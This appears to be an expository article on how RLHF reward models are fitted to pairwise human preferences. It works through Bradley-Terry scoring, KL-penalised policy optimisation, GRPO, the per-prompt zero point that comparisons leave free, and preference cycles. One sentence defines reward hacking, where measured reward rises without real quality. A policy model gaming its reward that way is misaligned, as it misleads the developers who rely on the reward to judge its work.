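# Scalar rewards from pairwise preferences: the missing zero point, reference responses, and bounded or negative reward

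## How comparisons between responses become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A judge, usually a paid contractor and sometimes another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

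The judge compares two responses without scoring either, but the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each response on its own. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes how developers mostly train the reward model as a classifier that tells a chosen response from a rejected one, and then use its raw output as the reward for a single response. To get individual scores from comparisons, developers usually assume that every response has a hidden score and that differences between these scores explain the judges' choices.

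### Collecting the comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four responses and asked them to pick the best, rather than give each a number. In their first experiments, people had struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had also used comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Each clip lasted a second or two, contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the tasks.

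Later projects collected far more comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

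Judges often disagree. Pairs of InstructGPT contractors gave the same answer about 73% of the time, and the researchers in the summarisation project agreed with one another at about the same rate. Any model of these data therefore has to predict probabilities. Many interfaces also let judges mark a response as "much better" or only slightly better, but Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone reduces these grades to chosen and rejected before training.

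### From choices to scores

The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, replaces each strength with the exponential of a score, which can be any real number. After a line of algebra the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂:

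P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here r(x,y) is the raw score of response y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

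The sigmoid also follows from a model of how judges choose, set out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). Suppose the judge perceives each response's score with some random error and picks the response whose score looks higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the sigmoid. A different distribution would give a somewhat different curve.

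Suppose three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have raw scores 2, 0 and −1. A leads B by 2 points, so it beats B with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Likewise, B beats C with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and A beats C with probability σ(3) = 0.95. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change these probabilities, so the comparisons do not determine the scale's zero point.

Developers start from the other end, of course: they have the choices and need the scores. They look for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising, over all the pairs in the dataset, the average of

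loss = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response that the judge chose and y⁻ the one that the judge rejected. (The formula is easy to get wrong. Ziegler and colleagues print their four-way version without the minus sign, and *The Alignment Ceiling* has the two scores the wrong way round.)

Suppose the current scores put A two points above B. The loss is 0.13 if a judge picks A and 2.13 if the judge picks B. Training on each choice raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the opposite outcome, which is 0.12 when the judge picks A and 0.88 when the judge picks B. If 88 judges in 100 pick A, these changes cancel, since 88 × 0.12 = 12 × 0.88, and the gap stays at 2. The fitted gap between two scores is therefore the log-odds of the judges' preference, at least where one set of scores can match all the pairs at once.

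Fitting a reward model to pairwise comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces downstream. The model's raw score is not an absolute measure of quality.

### One response in, one number out

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The network takes the prompt and one response as input and computes the number from its internal state at the last token. During training, it processes the chosen and rejected responses separately, and the loss then subtracts one number from the other. Because the network never processes both responses together, it can score a single response after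 training.

The InstructGPT reward models had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest policy, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch element solved the problem. In a cross-validation experiment, the reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

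A pairwise preference model differs from a reward model that scores single responses, although papers sometimes use the same name for both. It takes the prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) bases its training method on such a model and does not use individual scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) relates the two kinds of model by using the log-odds of the pairwise probability as a score for the pair. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which that pair score equals r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) for some function r that scores a single response to the prompt.

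Scoring each response separately restricts the preferences a model can express. If a reward model prefers A to B with probability 0.88 and B to C with probability 0.73, the reward gaps are 2 and 1. They add up to 3, so the model must prefer A to C with probability 0.95. A pairwise preference model could output 0.95, 0.6, or 0.3 for that comparison, but it gives no score for A alone. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production conversational system whose developers use both types of model. The single-response scores guide reinforcement learning. The team uses both models to estimate win rates when evaluating a new version, partly to guard against reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but quality does not.

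### Optimising the reward under a KL penalty

In the last step developers train the policy, that is, the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt. Maximising the reward alone works badly. Ziegler and colleagues expected it to yield incoherent text even in a toy task whose reward was the output of a sentiment classifier. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the initial policy π₀, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. They maximise

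E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts its weight on responses that π₀ rarely produces. The coefficient β sets the price. In practice developers subtract each response's own share of the penalty from its score, which gives a penalised reward R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model was trained.

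This objective has an exact solution, which Ziegler and colleagues use and which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full:

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, the probability of each response y is its initial probability π₀(y|x) times exp(r(x,y)/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

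If A, B and C start with equal probabilities and β = 1, their multipliers are exp(2) = 7.39, exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) = 0.37. Dividing each multiplier by their sum, 8.76, gives the β = 1 column below.

| Response | Raw score | Initial probability | Optimal, β = 2 | Optimal, β = 1 | Optimal, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
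| C | −1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The best policy still sometimes produces C, because always answering A would increase the penalty by more than the reward. A policy that always answered A would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of log 3 = 1.10, for a net of 0.90. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.65 and a penalty of 0.57, for a net of 1.07. At that optimum, the penalised reward R is 1.07 for all three responses. If one had a higher R, the policy could still improve by moving probability towards it.

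If A and B start with equal probabilities, then at β = 1 the policy produces them in the ratio 88 to 12, the same ratio in which the judges choose them. A smaller β exaggerates the judges' preference, so at β = 0.5 the policy produces A about 55 times as often as B.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, because it sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment task by sampling many continuations from the initial policy and reweighting them. After two million continuations, their trained policy was still well short of the estimated optimum, but more training closed most of the gap. Rafailov and colleagues don't need to compute Z(x), because it cancels when they compare two responses to the same prompt. This lets them train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

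### The policy gradient and the baseline

Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by trial. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

R(x,y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more likely. Ordinary supervised training moves the parameters the same way to make each example text more likely. The only difference, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that the reward weights each generated response. A large positive weight makes the response much more likely, a small positive weight makes it slightly more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. InstructGPT and the summarisation models used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version of this update that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

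Most algorithms first subtract a baseline b from the reward, so the weight becomes R(x,y) − b. Only responses with rewards above the baseline then become more likely. A baseline that is the same for every response to a prompt leaves the update unchanged on average, and a well-chosen one makes it less noisy. PPO gets its baseline from another network, the critic or value function, which learns to predict the reward. This takes a lot of memory and compute because the critic is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

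*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original experiments. The weight of each response, its advantage, is its reward minus the mean reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage of yᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The KL penalty is a separate term in the training loss and is not part of this calculation. *DeepSeekMath* argues that the group mean suits reward models because they also learn from comparisons between responses to the same question.

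In a group that contains A, B and C once each, the mean reward is 0.33, and the differences from it are 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. Dividing by the standard deviation of 1.25 gives advantages of 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which shrinks all three. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things the estimate depends on.) B has a raw score of 0, and the update makes it less likely because A was in the group. If the policy had instead generated B once and C twice, the mean would be −0.67, and the same update would make B more likely.

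## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined

B's raw score of 0 in the last example does not mean that B is a neutral or average response. Even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true and developers could collect unlimited judgements, the comparisons would not determine where zero lies or how much better one response is than another.

### A free constant for every prompt

Take any raw scores r(x,y) and any function C(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and let r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

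r′(x,y₁) − r′(x,y₂) = [r(x,y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x,y₂) + C(x)] = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)

The loss depends only on this difference, so r and r′ have the same loss on every pair. More pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish them, so A, B and C could just as well have scores of 102, 100 and 99.

C(x) can take a different value for every prompt, so scores for different prompts can't be compared. Suppose A answers a question about tax and scores 2, while D and E are poems written for another prompt and score 5 and 4. D seems to be 3 points better than A. If we subtract 10 from both poems' scores, D becomes 7 points worse than A, but the probabilities of the judges' choices stay the same. A dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 such constants free.

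Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out in *Poolwise* (2026) that adding a separate constant to the rewards for each prompt preserves the ranking of the responses to that prompt, the reward model's accuracy on pairs, and the choice of the best of n responses. It can change any decision that pools responses to different prompts, such as keeping the top-scoring 30% of a dataset for training.

Statisticians who rank a single set of items also have one undetermined constant for the whole set, which they fix by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero. This gives A, B and C the same numbers that GRPO obtains before it divides by the standard deviation. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method in which a software-engineering model compares its own attempts at a task and receives an extra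 reward based on scores fitted to those comparisons. The method treats the scores as meaningful only within a group of attempts at the same task with the same outcome, and standardises them within that group. An attempt that is alone in its group gets an extra reward of zero because there is nothing to compare it with.

### Why a trained network still outputs definite numbers

In the proof, every score can vary freely. But a network computes all its scores from one set of weights, and those weights have particular values once training ends, so every response gets a definite score.

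The offsets arise in the final layer, which multiplies the network's internal state h(x,y) by a vector of weights w and, in some designs, adds a constant b. The constant cancels in the loss, so it receives no gradient and keeps its initial value unless the developers use weight decay, a form of regularisation that pulls weights towards zero. The part of h(x,y) that is the same for all responses to a prompt, such as the topic, cancels too. But when training adjusts w to separate good responses from bad ones, it also changes the product of w with that common part, so each prompt's offset drifts. Another random initialisation could produce different offsets without increasing the loss.

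*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines a reward model of about 7 billion parameters that gave the response "I don't know" a score of −7.19. That score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. "Paris is the capital of France" scored higher, and so did a joke. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) report that their best reward model gave scores between −33.50 and 2.654 to the responses in RewardBench, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. A response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be chosen or rejected. Using zero as the line between good and bad would therefore have classified many chosen responses as bad.

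Although the loss does not control the offsets, they can still carry information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, to score four responses to each of 378 prompts. People had rated the responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of responses with the highest raw scores had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then estimated each prompt's offset from the scores of separately generated responses, subtracted it, and selected the top 30% again. The average rating fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and two of the models trained on pairwise preferences had the largest falls.

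So the offsets were higher, on average, for prompts with better responses. A plausible reason is that a network detects faults such as rambling in much the same way for every prompt, so when all the responses to a prompt ramble, it gives them all lower scores. The loss does not guarantee this pattern, so a developer who relies on it has to check it against outside ratings.

### How often judges prefer a response, and how much it matters

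Within one prompt, the comparisons do fix the score differences, but these are log-odds of preference, not differences in quality. Suppose two responses are identical except for a typo, and 99 judges in 100 notice it and pick the clean version. The gap between their scores is log(99/1) = 4.6, more than twice the gap between A and B. The typo produces the larger gap even if it hardly matters and B gets the tax rules wrong, an error that 12 judges in 100 failed to notice.

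*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a starker example with two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Judges would choose almost unanimously in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

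The model of noisy judges shows how the stakes drop out. Let q₁ and q₂ be the true qualities of two responses, and let b be the typical size of a judge's error. With Gumbel errors,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ((q₁ − q₂)/b)

The fitted score gap is thus (q₁ − q₂)/b, the difference in quality measured in units of judges' error. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that b can be absorbed into the scores. That would be harmless if b were the same for every pair, but b varies because some differences are much easier to see than others. Suppose a typo lowers quality by 0.1 units and judges' error in assessing typos is 0.02, which gives a gap of 5. A legal mistake lowers quality by 10 units, but the judges are not lawyers and their error is also 10, so the gap is 1. The legal mistake lowers quality a hundred times as much as the typo, but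 the reward for avoiding it is a fifth as large.

When all the judges prefer the same response, no finite reward gap minimizes the loss. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Such cases are common because, as Whitfill and Slocum observe, preference datasets typically contain only one judgement for each pair, which leaves no room for disagreement. Gaps stay finite because the same weights must also fit other pairs and because developers stop training early. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models for a single pass over the data because further passes led to overfitting and a much higher loss on held-out pairs.

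The stakes matter most when a policy has to give up something on one prompt to gain on another. Whitfill and Slocum imagine a language model that avoids a critical medical error, worth 100 units, and a rival that does slightly better on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no algorithm that sees only which response won can always select the most preferred feasible model, because different preferences over models can produce identical comparisons. The theorem assumes each judgement is a fixed yes or no, so it leaves open whether an algorithm could learn the stakes from how often judges disagree. The typo example is an argument that it couldn't, because how often judges disagree reflects how visible a difference is rather than how much it matters.

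They also tracked 100 validation examples while training a policy directly on comparisons. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Some of that may be ordinary overfitting, but it shows that training can improve performance on some prompts at the expense of others without any data on which prompts matter more.

Their remedy is to ask judges how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and to fit the score gap to that amount w by minimising

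(r(x,y′) − r(x,y) − w)²

Five labelers priced the difference between the two responses in more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that each pair took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A complete answer about data structures was worth 6.34 more than a response containing only the error message "#NAME?". A slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than the other response. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices, but the test favored the first model because only it had been trained on amounts. The labelers spent no real money. C(x) cancels here as well, so a price for the improvement from y to y′ does not show whether either response is good.

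Wang and colleagues asked annotators whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied the loss for each pair by m = 1, 2 or 3. If every judge of a pair gives the same grade, m multiplies the whole loss for that pair and doesn't change the reward gap that minimizes it. The weights then mainly determine which pairs the network fits most closely when it cannot fit them all. When the grades differ, the gap can change. If 88 judges find A slightly better and 12 find B much better, the weights are 88 and 36, and the gap falls from 1.99 to 0.89.

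### Sparse comparisons and comparisons across prompts

Real preference datasets contain far fewer comparisons than the unlimited number assumed so far. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot rankings, where one analysis covered 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons. But estimating N unrelated scores takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N.

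Reward models avoid this problem by predicting the score from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the differences between fitted scores converge to the true differences as the number of comparisons grows, so the model recovers the true reward up to an additive constant. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the text's embedding (the list of numbers with which a network represents it), that preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, and that training comes close enough to the best fit. The error bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is a preference probability. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and 101 when p is 0.99. Because near-unanimous pairs therefore give poor estimates of the difference in reward, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

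Their result leaves one constant free, rather than one for each prompt, because their mathematics allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. If each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, the convergence holds only within prompts, and each prompt keeps its own constant C(x). Comparing poem D with tax answer A would link the constants for those two prompts, and a chain of such comparisons through the whole dataset would leave a single constant free. The scores would then show whether D was better than A, but not whether either was good.

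In simulations, cross-prompt comparisons also gave better reward models. Sun and colleagues replaced human judges with a "golden" reward model with added noise. They trained reward models on 40,000 of its choices and used each one to select the best of 500 responses to a test prompt. The golden model gave higher scores to the responses selected by models trained on cross-prompt pairs, and the advantage was greatest when the two responses to a training prompt were similar in quality.

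The gain comes from easier comparisons. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 around each prompt's average, and the averages also have a standard deviation of 1. Judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model will then pick the better response in about 73% of same-prompt pairs and 78% of cross-prompt pairs.

The simulated judge had a score for every response, so it could easily rank a poem against tax advice. People might find that comparison hard or even meaningless, and the experiments involved no people. C(x) also cancels when the task is to choose the best of 500 responses to one prompt. The gains therefore reflect cleaner training labels and don't show whether the models learned correct offsets.

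### Labels that fix a zero

To fix a zero, judges have to assess a response on its own. The simplest such label is "good" or "bad". A developer can fit a score s(x,y) so that

P(good | x,y) = σ(s(x,y))

The score is then the log-odds that a judge calls the response "good", and zero is the point at which judges are evenly split. If 88% of judges call A good, 50% call B good and 27% call C good, the scores are 2, 0 and −1. Adding 100 to each score no longer fits the data, because 73% of the labels for C are "bad" and each would have a loss of 99. The zero still depends on the question judges are asked. More responses pass as "acceptable" than as "excellent", so asking whether a response is acceptable gives higher scores.

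Sun and colleagues test a classifier that looks similar but uses comparisons. They label each response as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier on single responses, and use its log-odds as the reward. This classifier generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model in their simulations, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. But a reward of zero means only that a response has an even chance of winning against the responses judges happened to compare it with, so an excellent response will score about 0 if every response to the prompt is excellent.

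Numerical ratings fix a zero as well. With a rating hᵢ for each response, the developer minimises the average of (rᵢ − hᵢ)². Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split this error, for the responses to one prompt, into two parts:

average of (rᵢ − hᵢ)² = variance of (rᵢ − hᵢ) + (mean of r − mean of h)²

Shifting the scores by C(x) leaves the variance unchanged and alters only the last term. Suppose A, B and C have ratings of 4, 2 and 1. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 have the right differences, so the variance term is zero, but they are all 2 points too low, which gives an error of 4. Scores of 102, 100 and 99 also have the right differences, but they are all 98 points too high, which gives an error of 98² = 9,604.

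To test what the last term contributes, the researchers trained otherwise identical reward models with the correct mean ratings, with mean ratings shuffled among the prompts, and with no mean term. They trained on 5,239 prompts and tested on 1,123 others. When the larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, selected the top 30% of responses, those chosen by the model with correct means were rated 0.12 points higher than those chosen by the model without a mean term. But the model without a mean term was slightly more accurate on pairs, at 76.1% against 75.3%. A developer who chose between them by pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, would have picked the one that was worse at selecting data across prompts.

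### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

If ratings determine more about the reward than comparisons do, they might produce better reward models. Few datasets allow a fair test because most contain only one kind of label. Wang and colleagues collected preferences for pairs of responses that already had helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Most pairs had three to five annotators, and 7,118 pairs remained after filtering. They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and measured how often each scored the chosen response in RewardBench above the rejected one.

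| Training | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, ordinary Bradley-Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, loss weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with the ordinary loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with the weighted loss | 93.7 |

Training on ratings and training on preferences worked about equally well, provided that the preference training used the strength of each preference. Combining them in two stages worked best, and exaggerating the second stage's change to the network's weights raised accuracy to 94.1%. These differences are small. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, and one score fell from 93.7% to 93.3% when they removed training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark.

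Ratings and preference labels seem to contain different information. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response. Ratings miss that detail, but they have a defined meaning, with 4 for perfectly helpful and 0 for not helpful. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend models trained on ratings for filtering data by an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry models for RLHF. RewardBench could not have tested the first recommendation, because it compares responses to the same prompt, so any prompt-dependent term C(x) cancels.

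Ordinal models combine comparisons with a rating scale. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the reward model output a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn for the first exceeds a rating drawn for the second. For example, if the first response is equally likely to get 6 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the second is equally likely to get 5 or 6, the first draws the higher rating with probability 0.75. The probability is still 0.75 if all these ratings are three lower, so a bounded scale limits how far the ratings can shift together but doesn't prevent the shift.

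The method's developers remove this ambiguity by adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which push each response's probability into the matching part of the scale. Across models of four sizes, the labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. Excluding RewardBench, which the developers suspect overlaps with the training data, average accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Anchoring the scale therefore did little or no harm to the models' ability to pick the better response.

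The usual objection to ratings is that people use scales differently. Suppose that rater k reports aₖ + bₖq for a response of quality q, where bₖ is positive and a lenient rater has a high aₖ. If a lenient rater grades tax answers and a strict one grades poems, the reward model learns to score tax answers higher. When one rater compares two responses, aₖ cancels and bₖ does not affect which of them wins. Comparisons are therefore unaffected by how each rater uses the scale, but for the same reason they cannot determine a zero point. Whitfill and Slocum add that the points on a rating scale are not proper quantities, since a response rated 1 out of 5 is not one-fifth as good as a response rated 5.

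The evidence suggests that these habits add noise to the ratings but leave them informative. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. For graded preferences, it was 0.49 before filtering and 0.88 after they discarded outlying judgements and pairs without a clear winner. In the experiment with shuffled means, the correct mean ratings led to selections rated 0.11 to 0.12 points higher than the shuffled ones did. However, the test ratings came from the same annotation project, so any habit the raters shared on certain kinds of prompt would have counted as signal.

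A developer can correct for leniency by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. This works if every rater sees a similar mix of responses. But zero then represents the average response in that mix, so a response's reward again depends on which other responses the rater saw.

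## When no single score fits the comparisons

Because the constant C(x) is free, many sets of scores can match the same choices. But for some collections of choices no scores fit, so the Bradley-Terry model gets at least one of the judges' preferences wrong.

### The cycle condition

In the running example, A is 2 points above B and B is 1 point above C, so A should be 3 points above C. But if judges prefer A to C with probability 0.6, that comparison puts A only about 0.4 points above C. No three scores can produce all three gaps, even though the judges' preferences give a clear ranking of A, then B, then C.

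To test for this problem, go round a closed loop of comparisons and add up the log-odds. Here the steps are 2 from A to B, 1 from B to C and −0.4 from C back to A, which makes 2.6. If scores existed, each step would be a difference between two scores, and the differences would cancel by the time the loop returned to A. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the converse also holds. Write ℓ(y,y′) for the log-odds that a judge prefers y to y′. For a connected set of comparisons, none of them unanimous, scores exist if and only if

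ℓ(y₁,y₂) + ℓ(y₂,y₃) + … + ℓ(y_K,y₁) = 0 for every cycle of comparisons

We can construct the scores by giving one response a score of 0 and adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to each other response. The condition guarantees that every chain to a given response has the same total.

Most preference datasets cannot fail this test, because there are no loops to check when each response appears in only one comparison. A good fit to such data is therefore weak evidence that a single score exists.

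*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three responses and three groups of people. The first group always prefers response 2 to response 1, the second always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each group picks at random between the responses in the other two pairs. If the groups are equally large, response 2 beats response 1 with probability 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. In the same way, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, each with probability 2/3.

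Each of these log-odds is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so they sum to 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 around the cycle, and Response 1's score would have to be 2.08 points higher than itself, which is impossible. When all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, and the policy earns the same reward for any of the three responses.

### Scores that depend on which pairs the judges saw

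Now suppose the dataset contains only two of the three pairs. There is no longer a cycle, so a set of scores fits the data exactly:

| Pairs in the dataset | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 3 |
| 2–3 and 3–1 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 3–1 and 1–2 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 0 | 2 |
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The people are the same in every row, but any of the three responses can get the highest score. Only comparisons of the missing pair would reveal the problem, because the scores perfectly predict held-out comparisons of the other two pairs. In the first row, the scores imply that response 3 beats response 1 with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 0.33.

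*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that whenever no set of scores reproduces the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution of responses sampled for comparison. If each response can have its own score, the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the sampled responses. Those averages change with the mix of responses, so the best-fitting scores change as well.

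*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* identifies this average as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, and shows that Bradley-Terry scores rank responses in the same order. Duplicate responses can change this ranking. Suppose the model that generates the responses writes response 1 in two wordings and the others in one, with all four texts equally likely. If a comparison between equivalent texts counts as half a win, the average win rates of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.46. Response 2 now gets the highest score because it beats the response that appears most often.

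Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so such duplicates are common. The survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but developers then have to decide how to measure how similar two texts are.

In principle, a pairwise preference model avoids this dependence on how often each pair appears, because with unlimited data it learns the probability for each pair separately. With limited data, it will be less accurate on the kinds of pairs it rarely sees. The difference between the pairwise model and the reward model matters when developers collect comparisons from each new version of the policy, because the new mix of pairs can change the reward model's scores even when nobody's preferences have changed.

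### How consistent judges produce inconsistent choices

The groups in the example are a little odd, since the first prefers 2 to 1 but has no preference between 3 and either of them. Cycles can also arise when each person has a consistent ranking. Suppose one person ranks the responses 3, 1, 2, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and a third ranks them 1, 2, 3. Two of the three prefer 1 to 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which no response beats both others.

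Pooling judgments from different people can violate the cycle condition even when the majority's ranking has no cycle. Suppose half the judges follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores of 8, 4 and 0 for three responses, while the other half choose at random. The first response beats the second with probability 0.74, and so does the second against the third, which gives log-odds of 1.05 for each comparison. The first beats the third with probability 0.75, or log-odds of 1.10, but a single set of scores would require the sum of the other two log-odds, 2.10.

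Psychologists have studied whether individuals themselves have cyclic preferences since at least Amos Tversky's work in 1969. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) compare human preferences to rock-paper-scissors when they argue for training image generators without a Bradley-Terry reward. The analogy illustrates a cycle but provides no evidence of how common cycles are.

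Limited attention is another possible cause. Xing models the log-odds of a judge's choice as

ℓ(y,y′) = d + a · Δ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the judge would see after careful thought, a is how much of that difference the judge notices, and d is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first response shown. The multiplier a is the inverse of the judges' error b from the previous section. If a is the same for every pair and d is zero, the careful scores multiplied by a satisfy the cycle condition. If a varies between pairs, the condition generally fails.

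In Xing's example, three responses, here called F, G and H, have careful scores of 2, 1 and 0. Judges easily see that G is better than H but have trouble seeing that F is better than either. The log-odds are 0.4 for F over G, 0.4 for F over H and 2 for G over H, so the majority is right about every pair. But the log-odds sum to 2 around the cycle instead of 0, so no single set of scores can match all three. The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for F, 1.11 for G and 0 for H. The fitted reward puts G first because G wins 64% of its comparisons on average and F only 60%.

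More comparisons of the same kind would not correct this ranking. Xing proves that if defaults can vary freely between pairs, any set of rewards can explain the observed choices.

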